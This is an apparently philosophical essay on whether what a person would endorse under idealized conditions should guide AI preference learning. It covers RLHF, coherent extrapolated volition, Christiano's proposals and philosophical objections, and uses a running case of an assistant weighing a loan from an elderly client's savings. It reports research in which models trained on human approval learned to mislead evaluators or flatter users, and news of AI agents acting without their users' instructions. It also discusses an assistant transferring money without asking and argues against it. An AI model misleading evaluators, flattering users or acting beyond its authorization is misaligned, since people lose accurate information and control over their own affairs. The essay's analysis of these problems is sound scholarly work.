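# When a Person's Hypothetical Endorsement Should Count in AI Preference Learning

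## What it means to learn from what a person would endorse

Preference learning trains an AI system on evidence of what people want or approve of. Developers of language models rely on it because they cannot write down a rule for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. The people who supply this evidence often lack time or facts, so some researchers propose aiming instead for what a person would endorse under better conditions. Endorsement here means considered approval of an option, an outcome or a way of being treated. The most ambitious version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which *Position* (2026) describes as what humanity would collectively want if it were more rational, knowledgeable and united. The result of any such proposal depends on which better conditions it allows.

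### How people's comparisons train a system

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure, known as RLHF. Developers start with a language model already trained on a large body of text and train it further to imitate answers that people wrote. People then compare pairs of the model's answers to the same question and choose one from each pair. The developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer to predict how people would rank it. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

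In one comparison from PRISM, a public dataset, two models answered a question about who the president of South Africa is. One said Jacob Zuma. The other said Cyril Ramaphosa and added that politics changes and that a recent source is worth checking. The person chose the second answer, but that choice alone does not show whether they knew the right name or just liked the careful tone.

Most reward models rest on an equation that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the hidden values of two answers, then

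probability of choosing a over b = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If two answers have equal values of r, the predicted chance that a person chooses the first is 50 percent. A lead of 1 raises it to 73 percent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 percent. Developers look for the values of r that make people's actual choices most likely. The predictions depend only on differences between values, so adding ten to every r would not change them. Developers can therefore learn from comparisons that a person ranks one answer above another, but not that both are bad for them.

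The last training step usually penalizes the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour. Without this penalty, the model can learn to give answers that score well only because of mistakes in the reward model. Newer methods such as direct preference optimization skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. Neither the penalty nor these newer methods correct mistakes in the human judgments.

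### When present approval misleads

Sometimes people approve of an answer because they believe something false. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an online shopping experiment with 200 participants. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask a chatbot about product features that the shop page did not show. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and participants rated the chatbot again. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback scored 3.74 out of 5 at first and 2.65 the second time, while one trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome scored 3.69 and then 3.71. Their first ratings were nearly the same, but the regret rate, based on buyers' decisions to keep or return the product, was 64 percent for the first chatbot and 23 percent for the second. The training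 feedback came from another language model playing the shopper, so the experiment is better evidence of how people rate such chatbots than of how training on real shoppers' ratings would affect them.

The effect of haste is harder to isolate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). There were two possible answers, so guessing would be wrong half the time. Evaluators were wrong 41 to 43 percent of the time, even before the model had any feedback training. The correct answers came from readers without a time limit, but those readers had not judged the same model outputs, so we can't tell how much of the error came from the time limit.

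Wen and colleagues also reported that feedback training made the evaluators worse, but the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* disputes that finding. It reports that the training code had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 percent of examples lacked the information needed to answer. In a rerun of only one setting, with full passages and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. The rerun did not repeat the human study, and the post accepts the general point that optimizing for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them.

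Pressure can make approval unreliable even when the person has the facts and plenty of time. Suppose a patient agrees to an operation because her daughter insists on it. Under the UK National Health Service's public guidance, *Consent to treatment*, pressure from family counts against valid consent just as pressure from medical staff does. A developer who recorded the patient's agreement as her own preference would be learning her daughter's preference instead.

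Flattery is a milder influence, and chatbots readily flatter. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Those who talked to the flattering version judged themselves 25 percent more in the right, were 10 percent less willing to repair the conflict, and rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that when users in another experiment could choose, a majority chose the flattering chatbot because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because of the quality of its advice. Still, a flattering assistant can give good advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a measurably flattering model made people's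 choices more accurate on average where a correct answer existed. People may therefore rate an assistant highly whether it improves their decisions or makes them less willing to repair a conflict.

### A person, a condition and an option

Let p be the actual person whose life or choice is at stake, as they are now, and let x be the option under consideration. A condition C is a stated change to p, and the hypothetical person p_C is p as they would be if C held. Ordinary preference learning uses evidence of whether p approves of x. The alternative is to learn whether p_C endorses x.

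In the shopping experiment, p is the shopper at the till, x is the purchase, and C is learning whether the television really has 8K resolution. The researchers could create C and see what happened. More often, C is never met, and someone has to estimate what p_C would have thought.

A condition C is admissible if the endorsement it produces has a claim to count for p. Without some such restriction, C could be a strong sedative or an hour with a skilled salesman, and a developer could find some p_C who endorses almost any x. The condition also must not contain the answer, as in "p, once she is wise enough to refuse". Even "if she knew more" is incomplete until someone specifies which facts she would learn, and from whom.

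The condition can also be the passage of time. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines "reflective endorsement" as the degree to which a person still supports a course of events when judging it by their preferences at some later time T. One advantage is that the later person will normally exist and can answer questions. However, the verdict depends on the choice of T, and the AI system may have been influencing the person all along.

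p may also have no opinion for C to improve. According to *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), people in unfamiliar situations rarely have ready-made preferences and form them by reflecting. If that is right, p_C's endorsement of x can be an opinion that p did not have in any form before.

### Ruth's loan

Ruth is 78, and an AI assistant manages her savings of $400,000. Would she endorse lending $120,000, or 30 percent of her savings, to her nephew's business? Here p is Ruth and x is the loan.

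The assistant can ask Ruth, but her reply will show only whether she approves today, not whether she would approve after reading the business's accounts, after a month's thought, or without her nephew in the room. Each of these conditions is a different C, and Ruth might approve under some but not others. The case doesn't specify what the accounts show, how well Ruth follows the figures, or how hard her nephew has pressed her.

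I assume here that Ruth's bank lets the assistant make transfers, though many American banks would not. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab said in a single week of October that outside AI agents could not move customers' money, although authorized connections could still read balances. A few days later, Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) relayed a report that some agents had attempted actions apparently without their users' instructions. A person in the banking industry said that a bank still cannot treat such a transaction as unauthorized if the customer had shared the login. So Ruth could authorize a transfer, in the bank's sense, just by sharing her password, even if she had never thought about the loan.

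### Three jobs for a hypothetical endorsement

Suppose the assistant knows that Ruth_C, the version of Ruth who meets condition C, endorses the loan. What this implies for the actual Ruth depends on what the endorsement is for.

Ruth_C's endorsement might define what is good for Ruth. On this view, the loan is good for Ruth because Ruth_C endorses it, and there is no further fact for Ruth_C to get wrong. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano similarly defines the value of a possible world as how good he would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection". An AI system could act on its best estimate of the outcome of that reflection and allow for its uncertainty.

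If Ruth_C's endorsement defines what is good for Ruth, then any ignorance or confusion left in Ruth_C becomes part of that definition. This is a reason to add more facts and reflection to C, but every addition makes Ruth_C less like the woman who will live on the remaining $280,000. Christiano notices a version of this difficulty. He writes that people might have to think so long to evaluate whole possible worlds that they would become very different people, and he suggests judging individual actions instead because these are "close to home".

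A hypothetical endorsement can also be evidence of what is good for a person. Perhaps what is good for Ruth depends on things other than her endorsement, such as whether she can pay for care at 85 and whether she stays close to her nephew. Ruth_C is then well placed to judge what is good for Ruth, but she can still be mistaken. Liu and colleagues similarly treat human feedback as partial observations of an underlying utility. When endorsement is used as evidence, C only has to make Ruth's judgment more reliable. An hour with the accounts might be enough, and the assistant could weigh her answer against her spending records.

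In the shopping experiment, Liang and colleagues could directly test whether ratings were good evidence, because they could score each decision by whether the product met the requirement and how much the buyer overpaid. Immediate ratings of the chatbot trained on later feedback rose and fell with that score, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback. The strength of a shopper's approval as evidence therefore depended on which chatbot the shopper had just used, but nobody has a comparable score for Ruth's loan.

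The third job is to justify taking an action that affects someone without asking them. Here it matters whether x is the action itself or the action taken without asking. Ruth_C might endorse the loan but reject "my assistant lends the money without asking me", so proof that she endorses the loan is little evidence that she endorses lending the money without asking. The condition probably also has to stay closer to the actual Ruth. Ten years of study might make Ruth_C a better judge of small businesses, but it is hard to see how it would give her more authority over Ruth's money than Ruth has.

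Medicine gives the actual person's answer priority. The NHS guidance allows emergency treatment to save the life of an unconscious patient, who cannot consent. But if an adult has the capacity to decide and refuses a treatment, clinicians must respect the refusal, even if the patient will die and even if a calmer or better-informed version of the patient might have accepted. Philosophers disagree about whether consent that nobody gave can permit anything. Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) argues that it sometimes makes a moral difference. For AI, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns of assistants that paternalistically make decisions at odds with users' own conception of their preferences or well-being. If Ruth's assistant has good evidence that a well-informed Ruth would lend the money, it has a reason to show her the accounts and raise the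 question, but it would need some further reason to make the transfer.

### What the law checks in a real consent

The law has long experience of deciding when a person's yes should count, and the NHS guidance states the three usual requirements for medical treatment:

- **Information:** the person must receive an account of what the treatment involves, its benefits and risks, any reasonable alternatives and what will happen without it.
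- **Capacity:** the person must be able to understand that information and use it to make the decision.
- **Voluntariness:** the decision must be the person's own, free of pressure from medical staff, friends or family.

Each requirement suggests a set of possible conditions. Under C, Ruth might see the business's accounts, regain her concentration if she is ill, or be free of her nephew's influence. The legal standards are fairly modest, since a patient can give valid consent without knowing everything about medicine or reflecting for years.

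*Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) gives a longer list of requirements for consent, intended for software agents that act on people's behalf. The list includes attention, and it requires whoever seeks the consent to be honest and not to dominate the other person. It also includes visibility, meaning that consent must be an observable communication. Ruth_C can meet the other requirements for some choices of C, but no choice of C can make her endorsement visible, because the actual Ruth has not said anything.

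## How alignment proposals describe the hypothetical person

An AI system can act on a hypothetical endorsement only if someone first writes down the condition C. The best-known attempts come from researchers thinking about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, so they concern the future of humanity rather than personal decisions such as a loan to a nephew. The researchers still have to decide what the hypothetical person learns, how long that person thinks, what else about the person changes and who sets these conditions.

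### Yudkowsky's four clauses

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. For harder choices, the AI needs a procedure that takes a detailed model of a person's mind, adds facts that the AI knows and the person doesn't, and works out what the person would want. Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligence act on the volition of humanity as a whole, which he describes as what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had characters closer to the ones they would like to have, and had spent longer growing up together.

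"Knew more" covers Fred's mistake about the boxes. "Thought faster" gives the person more time to think. You might plan to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but see a simpler way after another week's thought. Yudkowsky extends this clause to thinking smarter, for example with more neurons, so it can mean anything from a week's reflection to a different kind of brain.

Yudkowsky's condition that we "were more the people we wished we were" changes the hypothetical person's desires as well as their beliefs. In his example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but this is a rationalization for his hatred of Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and this belief would grow stronger over the years. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had wanted. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out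 of Fred's volition.

The example is easy because almost every reader sides with Fred's belief against his hatred. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* points out that giving someone more self-control raises the question of which parts of them should control the others. If Ruth wishes she were both more generous and more careful with money, this clause does not settle whether Ruth_C would make the loan.

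The phrase "had grown up farther together" means that the extrapolation includes the influence of other people. Yudkowsky does not want to extrapolate the person you would become by making all your decisions alone in a padded cell, partly because social life can make people nicer. The procedure could leave out influences that are not worth extrapolating, such as the most appealing trash-talk television. Someone, or some part of the procedure, then has to judge which influences to include. In Ruth's case, that means judging whether another month of conversations with her nephew would help her grow or wear her down.

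The extrapolation starts from the mind of the actual person. On Arbital's account, if a pill would make you think it right to kill people, killing would still be wrong after you took it, because the standard comes from extrapolating your mind as it is now, before the pill. The person's own wishes also govern the extrapolation. Before working out what the volition of a person called Fred favours, the AI checks whether Fred would want a particular desire to count, which makes the procedure partly self-ratifying.

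Arbital's later version lists three changes for an individual: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge and self-control. The list no longer includes growing up together. The later version also adds a requirement that arguments meet standards of validity the person would endorse, because a superintelligence might find a spinning pattern of pixels that changes people's minds without giving them any reason.

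### How far an extrapolation may go

Yudkowsky measures the distance between the actual person and the extrapolated one by how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person. The distance is short if they would readily agree, medium if they would need long education and argument first, and long if they would find the result incomprehensible. If the business accounts show a large debt that Ruth has not heard about, "Ruth wouldn't want to make this loan" is probably a short-distance claim, unlike "Ruth would want to give all her savings to strangers after two centuries of moral philosophy."

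Yudkowsky thinks people helping their friends should extrapolate only a short distance, because humans extrapolate each other badly and are too ready to interfere for someone else's good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should defer to him. Yudkowsky does not apply this limit to a superintelligence. He thinks giving Fred a genie that warns him about a disastrous wish and then grants it anyway would be little different from killing him. Ruth's assistant is also software, but it may predict her no better than a friend would, so Yudkowsky's worry about unreliable extrapolation applies to it too.

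### When the extrapolations disagree

The weight given to an extrapolated wish also depends partly on its "spread" and "muddle". Spread is how unpredictable the wish is. Muddle is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. Volitions cohere where many people's wishes strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent, so this is not a majority vote.

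In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He imagines an 80 percent chance that our very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

The AI leaves options open where the future depends on choices that humanity has not yet made. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down. Within days of writing this scheme, Yudkowsky made its rules about coherence and influence optional in the starting design, because requiring wide agreement for every change might make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better.

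Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* proposes that if nearly everyone's extrapolated self objects to being turned into paperclips but these selves disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the former and leave the choice of toppings alone. If the method finds no agreement even about the paperclips, its designers have probably chosen a bad way to extrapolate people and should reconsider it. They cannot safely do this many times, because after a dozen attempts, the version that finally looks right may be the first one whose flaws are all hidden.

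The rule for combining people's wishes can do as much damage as a bad extrapolation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a model in which rival ethical views bargain as if in a parliament, and in its original form each had a random chance of becoming dictator if the talks failed. Thomas Cederborg saw what could happen if extrapolated people bargained this way. Suppose 1 percent of people want to create a hell for everyone else. Give that hell a value of −100 for the others, a good future a value of +1 and an empty future a value of 0. If the talks fail, the others can expect

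0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

They would do better to hand over the whole future in return for a promise not to create hell. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough not to use a random dictator as the starting point for bargaining. He also wrote that implementing coherent extrapolated volition probably wasn't a good idea for humans at their present intelligence.

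### Who sets Yudkowsky's conditions

In Yudkowsky's proposal, the programmers choose the initial procedure for extrapolating humanity's volition. The extrapolated volition may later replace that procedure with a better one. Yudkowsky accepts that different satisfactory starting points might lead to different end points. He argues that the programmers would be choosing a method, not writing their own moral views into the AI. But he acknowledges that this doesn't make them neutral, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

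The programmers also choose whose minds to extrapolate. Arbital proposes everyone now alive, including young children and people who have never heard of AI, partly because "everyone alive" is a simple group for people to agree on. The dead and other animals would get a say only if the extrapolated living decided to give them one. A reader's comment under the page disputes that the group is simple to agree on, arguing that a rich person might want to weight people by their present influence and a traditionalist might want to include everyone who ever lived. The reader does not think any of these choices is the obvious one.

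Deciding whether to check the result is also difficult. If ancient Greeks had built such an AI and looked at its plans, they might have cancelled them because too few people would die gloriously in battle, but without looking they might have missed a fault that turned the world into paperclips. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a single person who would see the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

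Arbital describes a more elaborate check. The AI extrapolates the project's contributors separately and gives their hypothetical selves a vote on the plan for everyone. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated decision-making that would ignore others' welfare if given the power to. A second rejection shuts the AI down, so the contributors have a veto, but only their hypothetical selves can use it. Even with these checks, Arbital recommends first building a more limited AI that carries out particular tasks.

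### Christiano's simulated person

Bostrom's name for this general approach is indirect normativity: designers give an AI a procedure for finding out what to value instead of a list of values. Yudkowsky's four clauses are far too loose for a computer program. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify such a goal precisely. The proposal works roughly as follows:

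1. Take a particular person and define a mathematical model of their brain.
2. Place the simulated person in an environment with an extremely powerful computer.
3. Let them deliberate for a very long time and then output a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score.
4. Have the AI choose the actions that it expects to score highest.

The AI would estimate what the simulated person would output, so nobody has to run the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this output to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2^100. That number is easy to define and very hard to compute exactly, but a mathematician can estimate it without counting the primes.

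Christiano gives the person time and computing power and lets them decide how to use both, without requiring them to become kinder or wiser. This avoids having to choose which of Fred's desires should take priority, but it makes the result depend heavily on what the person is like at the start. If they are overconfident or go about improving themselves badly, their mistakes become part of the goal.

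*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* also objects that the model of the brain, like every mathematical model, will be wrong somewhere, so the designers need to know what would make it good enough. A model that predicts a person well for an hour might drift far from them over thousands of simulated years, and nobody could check it against the real person over that time.

As far as Christiano knew, this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He later gave two more reservations. An AI capable of gaining power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. The simulated people would also be so unlike real ones that they might reach conclusions that were bad, or at least different from ours.

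### A chain of delegates

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study how to make an AI report what it knows, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault or only appears to be there on camera. In an appendix, they suppose that an AI can answer plain questions like this honestly, and consider how its answers could guide its actions. People cannot judge the distant future well, but they can usually tell which way they would like the next 24 hours to go.

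The proposal builds on these small judgments. Call the person today H₀:

1. The AI considers many actions and the possible futures that each might lead to. H₀ asks it about the people in those futures and picks a favourite, H₁, to decide on their behalf. Usually H₁ will be H₀ a day later, in a future where the day went well.
2. H₁ picks H₂ in the same way, and H₂ picks H₃. These people do not exist yet, so the AI predicts whom they would choose.
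3. After many steps, the AI takes the action today that it predicts the last person in the chain would like most.

H₀ might prefer as a successor a version of themselves who had dinner to one who missed it. They can also choose someone else, for example if they are about to die or think another person would decide more wisely. Over many steps, the successors learn more, until they can judge matters that H₀ would not understand. Because the future is uncertain, each person would have to choose a range of possible successors, with a probability for each. Christiano and colleagues think the resulting problems are solvable but do not solve them.

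Ruth may have no idea whether the loan is wise, but she could still compare a version of herself who spends a quiet weekend reading the accounts with one who spends it at her nephew's house, and say which she would rather trust with the decision. Nobody has to decide for her in advance that she needs ten years of study or less sympathy for her family.

The delegates stay closer to real people than the simulated person of 2012 because each is a possible future person living in the ordinary world. They eat, sleep and talk to others, and an AI protects them. Each also has the approval of the person just before. The AI mostly has to predict people much like those it already knows, and futures that any AI seeking long-term influence would need to think about anyway. However, H₃₀₀ might exist only in a very unlikely future, which the AI would have had little other reason to study. Christiano answers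 that the AI would reason about distant delegates only in general terms. It could expect them to want safety and resources without knowing their exact views.

The proposal also assumes that keeping people safe is fairly easy, and that people will accept an AI that mostly looks after basic needs and keeps options open while they work out what they want. Even if both assumptions hold, small errors can build up. If each handover had an independent 1 percent chance of going irreversibly wrong, a chain of 100 handovers, or just over three months at one a day, would have a 63 percent chance of failing.

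Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life carries the same risk, since people's choices today shape who they will be tomorrow. That is a fair reply about everyday mistakes, but most people do not live with a powerful AI or a rival searching for the one sequence of days that would change their values. Christiano and colleagues also consider this danger, using the example of a brilliant marketer who picks a ten-second advertisement that leads you, five years later, to devote your life to making paperclips. Nothing looks wrong along the way. But before seeing the advertisement, you would have been equally happy to watch many others, and almost all the versions of you who watched those think the paperclips are a bad idea. The AI could therefore distrust the one version that disagrees with the rest.

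This comparison would make a sane person breathing normal air the outlier if people slowly went mad in most of the atmospheres that an AI could imagine. Christiano and colleagues would therefore let the AI favour conditions like those that humans are adapted to. That is sensible, but it places a condition on the hypothetical person's surroundings that the delegates did not choose.

In a reply in *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, a writer from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which made the 2021 proposal, says the wider aim is for people to decide how they want to reflect and when AI should take part, without pressure to deploy a system before a competitor does. The writer adds that every proposal they have seen for replacing ordinary moral deliberation with AI seemed "really bad".

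### Armstrong's objection

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who works on AI and human values, argues that processes like these cannot define what is valuable, because we can already describe how they might fail. The people inside might give in to social pressure, or an ideal environment might change them for the worse in ways nobody predicted. They might also choose a "siren world", a future that looks wonderful to whoever evaluates it but is actually terrible. It seems perfectly possible for the process to go wrong and choose something bad, but this would be a contradiction if value meant whatever the process produced.

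One reply is that the people inside the process can read Armstrong's list too, so they could look out for any failure that we can describe today. They could isolate part of the group, watch it from outside, and stop if it began to change for the worse.

Armstrong does not trust the hypothetical participants to handle problems themselves, because they might miss a problem he had noticed, or notice it only after they had changed too much to care. Including many different people would make it more likely that someone notices, but would also make the group's social pressures harder to control. He thinks people should do more of the work before handing over to their wiser selves. A defender of the approach agrees that the participants need to know certain critical considerations from the start.

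The reply works best for failures that people can still recognize, such as a mistake in a calculation. It works much less well for changes that also damage their judgment. Armstrong's objection therefore counts most strongly against using a hypothetical endorsement to define what is good. If the endorsement is only evidence, designers can discount it when the process that produced it looks suspicious, and look for other evidence.

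### Endorsement on reflection in developers' documents

AI companies now use a much lighter version of the idea. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. Under this document, whether it is acceptable for a user to rely on Claude depends on whether the user would endorse that reliance on reflection. A shop owner who asks for a spreadsheet formula may be happy never to learn how it works, but a student who makes the same request with a spreadsheet exam next week probably would not be.

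This condition describes someone close to the actual person, and Claude can often ask the student what they want. But "on reflection" could mean a minute's thought or a year's, and the student's answer might depend on which. When Claude doesn't ask, it has to decide how much reflection to assume and predict what the student would say after it.

OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. *Enterprise Sycophancy (2026)* quotes the February 2025 version, under which the assistant may "politely push back" on a request that conflicts with the user's best interests. A person's best interests can differ from what they would endorse on reflection. The shop owner might be better off learning spreadsheets and still, after careful thought, not want to. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes substantial changes since the first version in 2024, so later versions may differ from the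 2025 wording. In the same document, the company argues that people need to know how and why AI treats them as it does so that they can challenge it. Users can hardly challenge a prediction of what they would endorse unless they know which conditions the AI assumed.

| Proposal | Information | Time | Changes to the self | Surroundings | Who sets the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition (Yudkowsky) | Relevant facts that the AI knows | From a little more thought to far beyond a human lifetime | Greater intelligence; closer to the person they wish to be | A simulated society growing up together | Programmers at first; extrapolated humanity may revise them |
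| Simulated person, 2012 (Christiano) | Whatever they can work out with a very powerful computer | Very long | None required; the person may choose some | A simulated environment | The designer, who also picks the person |
| Chain of delegates, 2021 (Christiano and colleagues) | The AI's honest answers, plus what each delegate learns | Many short steps | Gradual, as each delegate chooses a successor | Possible real futures, with AI protection | Each delegate, within limits that the designers set |
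| Reliance on Claude (Askell and colleagues) | Left to judgment | Left to judgment | Reflection only | The user's ordinary life | Anthropic sets the test; Claude applies it |

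## Why a hypothetical self's verdict should count at all

All these proposals, from Yudkowsky's to Anthropic's, assume that the hypothetical person's verdict has some authority over the actual person's. This is easy to accept in small cases. If Fred wants the diamond but asks for the wrong box, almost everyone would say that what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was counts for more than his request. Explaining why is harder, and the explanation affects which other hypothetical conditions are admissible.

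### Enoch's challenge

Subjectivists about well-being hold that things are good for a person because that person wants or favours them. On this view, chocolate ice cream is better for you than vanilla because you like it more, and there is no further fact about the flavours that you could be wrong about. But people often want things that turn out badly for them. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. Many subjectivists therefore say that what is good for her depends on what she would want if she were better informed.

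In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asked what entitles subjectivists to count a hypothetical self's verdict. Suppose you use your watch to find out the time. You have a good reason to keep the battery charged, because the correct time doesn't depend on your watch, and a charged watch is more likely to show it. Now suppose the correct time were simply whatever your watch showed. A flat battery could no longer mislead you, so you would have no reason to charge it.

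If something other than Ruth's desires makes the loan good or bad for her, showing her the accounts is like charging the battery. But if her desires determine this, it is unclear why the ones she has today don't already settle whether the loan is good for her.

Sobel sets out several answers that Enoch considers. Subjectivists could say that informed desires give more plausible results than actual ones. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that many theories could give plausible results, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Subjectivists could also point to everyday practice, as David Lewis did. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust our judgment more afterwards. Enoch thinks we do this because we believe, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value to discover. He allows subjectivists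 one way to avoid the objection, which is to say openly that they are revising our ordinary idea of value.

The challenge is therefore not a problem for a developer who treats Ruth_C's endorsement only as evidence, but that developer has to explain what besides endorsement makes the loan good or bad for Ruth.

### What Sobel and Dorsey can justify

Sobel agrees that idealizing is an attempt to see some fact more clearly, but he thinks the fact is what the option would be like, not whether it is good. He compares idealizing to a tasting to find someone's favourite ice cream. The organizers might clean the taster's palate between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They could do all this without knowing which flavour they were serving. These precautions make sense even if a flavour is the taster's favourite only because the taster likes it best.

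In Sobel's view, a desire that would not survive accurate information is not really a desire for the option as it is. If Ruth believes that her nephew's business has no debts when it has large ones, she is attracted to the idea of lending to a debt-free business, which his is not. She doesn't need to know everything to correct this mistake. The philosopher Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and Lewis only that they imagine the option accurately.

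Sobel also disputes Enoch's view that subjectivists should start from actual desires. Enoch's reason is that subjectivists don't want a person to be alienated from their own good. Sobel replies that people seldom feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. For example, people ask locals which restaurants are good, and it would be odd to refuse the advice as a threat to their own tastes. They are more likely to feel alienated from some desires they already have, such as a craving they wish would go away.

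Some critics suspect that subjectivists idealize just to get the answers they already believe in. Sobel finds this unlikely, because people often complain that nobody knows what a fully informed person would want. Enoch was not persuaded, and in his reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, he repeats that philosophers who base normative facts on people's responses rarely count every actual response.

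Sobel's reply works for false beliefs about the option. It gives no reason to make Ruth_C kinder or more self-controlled, because neither change would give her a more accurate picture of the loan. Sobel says that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it cannot forecast accurately. His argument therefore supports Yudkowsky's "knew more" and perhaps part of "thought faster", but not the clauses about becoming the people we wish we were or growing up together.

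The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked how different its roles in a subjectivist theory can be. He thinks subjectivism itself requires idealizing people's attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose. If he is right, Enoch is wrong that subjectivists have no reason to idealize, but Dorsey's argument does not support using the usual conditions, such as full information or full experience.

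If Ruth agrees to the loan late at night because she is tired of arguing, asking what she would say after a night's sleep may reveal what she already values. Asking what she would say after ten years of study may reveal what she would come to value. A good reason for using one of these idealizations may not be a reason for using the other.

### Carlsmith's three ways to choose a procedure

Even if subjectivists are entitled to idealize, they have to choose a procedure for doing it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" in a part of its software reserved for goals. You could give this robot far more knowledge and check that its goal had stayed the same. People's values aren't stored separately like this. They are mixed up with beliefs and habits, and the procedure is supposed to turn the mixture into coherent values. If a person's values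 are defined as whatever the procedure produces, nobody can test the procedure by checking whether it preserves them.

Carlsmith first considers whether some idealization procedure is right for everyone, whatever they think of it. The most promising candidate is full information, which would correct a man who is trying to make his puppy happy without knowing that it is an unconscious robot. But most of the cases that make idealization attractive are not like this. Suppose a woman wants her co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't. She could know everything about the co-worker and still have both desires. A procedure that removes the cruel one has to do more than inform her, perhaps by favouring empathy or calm. Carlsmith asks why what people want when they are calm should count for more than what they want when they are impassioned. Any answer seems to rest on a judgment about what is valuable,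 which the procedure was supposed to supply.

Full information might also produce someone too strange to have any authority. If you are deciding whether to put down your old dog, it seems odd to ask what the dog would want if it had the knowledge and intelligence of a god. A defender could reply that people, unlike dogs, often want to know more before they decide. That is a good reply, but it relies on people's own attitudes, so a defender who uses it gives up on finding a procedure that is right whatever people think.

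Another way is to use the person's actual attitudes to reflection. Perhaps Ruth trusts herself most after she has slept on a question and talked to her sister, so C could be a night's sleep and a conversation with her sister. This is attractive because the standard is Ruth's own, but Carlsmith finds several problems with it:

- Ruth may be torn about how to decide. Telling her to use the best method is like telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to vote on them using the best rule.
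- Her views about reflection would overrule her other attitudes, and it is not obvious why they should. When the woman wishes that she did not want her co-worker to suffer, the wish is also just a desire.
- She could never be wrong about how to reflect. If someone wanted to stop listening to evidence at 20 and keep the same beliefs for life, that would be their ideal procedure. In practice, people sometimes reject a way of thinking because it would make them give up something they cherish.

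One response to the last problem is to ask how Ruth would want to reflect if she were wiser, which is Carlsmith's remaining option of choosing the procedure by her idealized attitudes. But someone then has to define "wiser", and defining it as "idealized in the way that she would choose if she were idealized" is circular.

### Why self-ratification is too easy

A self-ratifying procedure seems to offer a way out, because the person who comes out of it approves of it and there is no need to consult anyone wiser. Carlsmith's objection is that brainwashing can pass this test too:

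1. Start with p, who cares about her friends and has no interest in paperclips. Let B be a course of brainwashing that makes her want as many paperclips as possible.
2. Ask p_B, the person who comes out, whether B was a good idea. She judges everything by the number of paperclips, and B has produced someone who will devote her life to making them. She says yes.
3. B is therefore self-ratifying. A careful brainwasher could even leave p_B convinced that B had helped her see the light.
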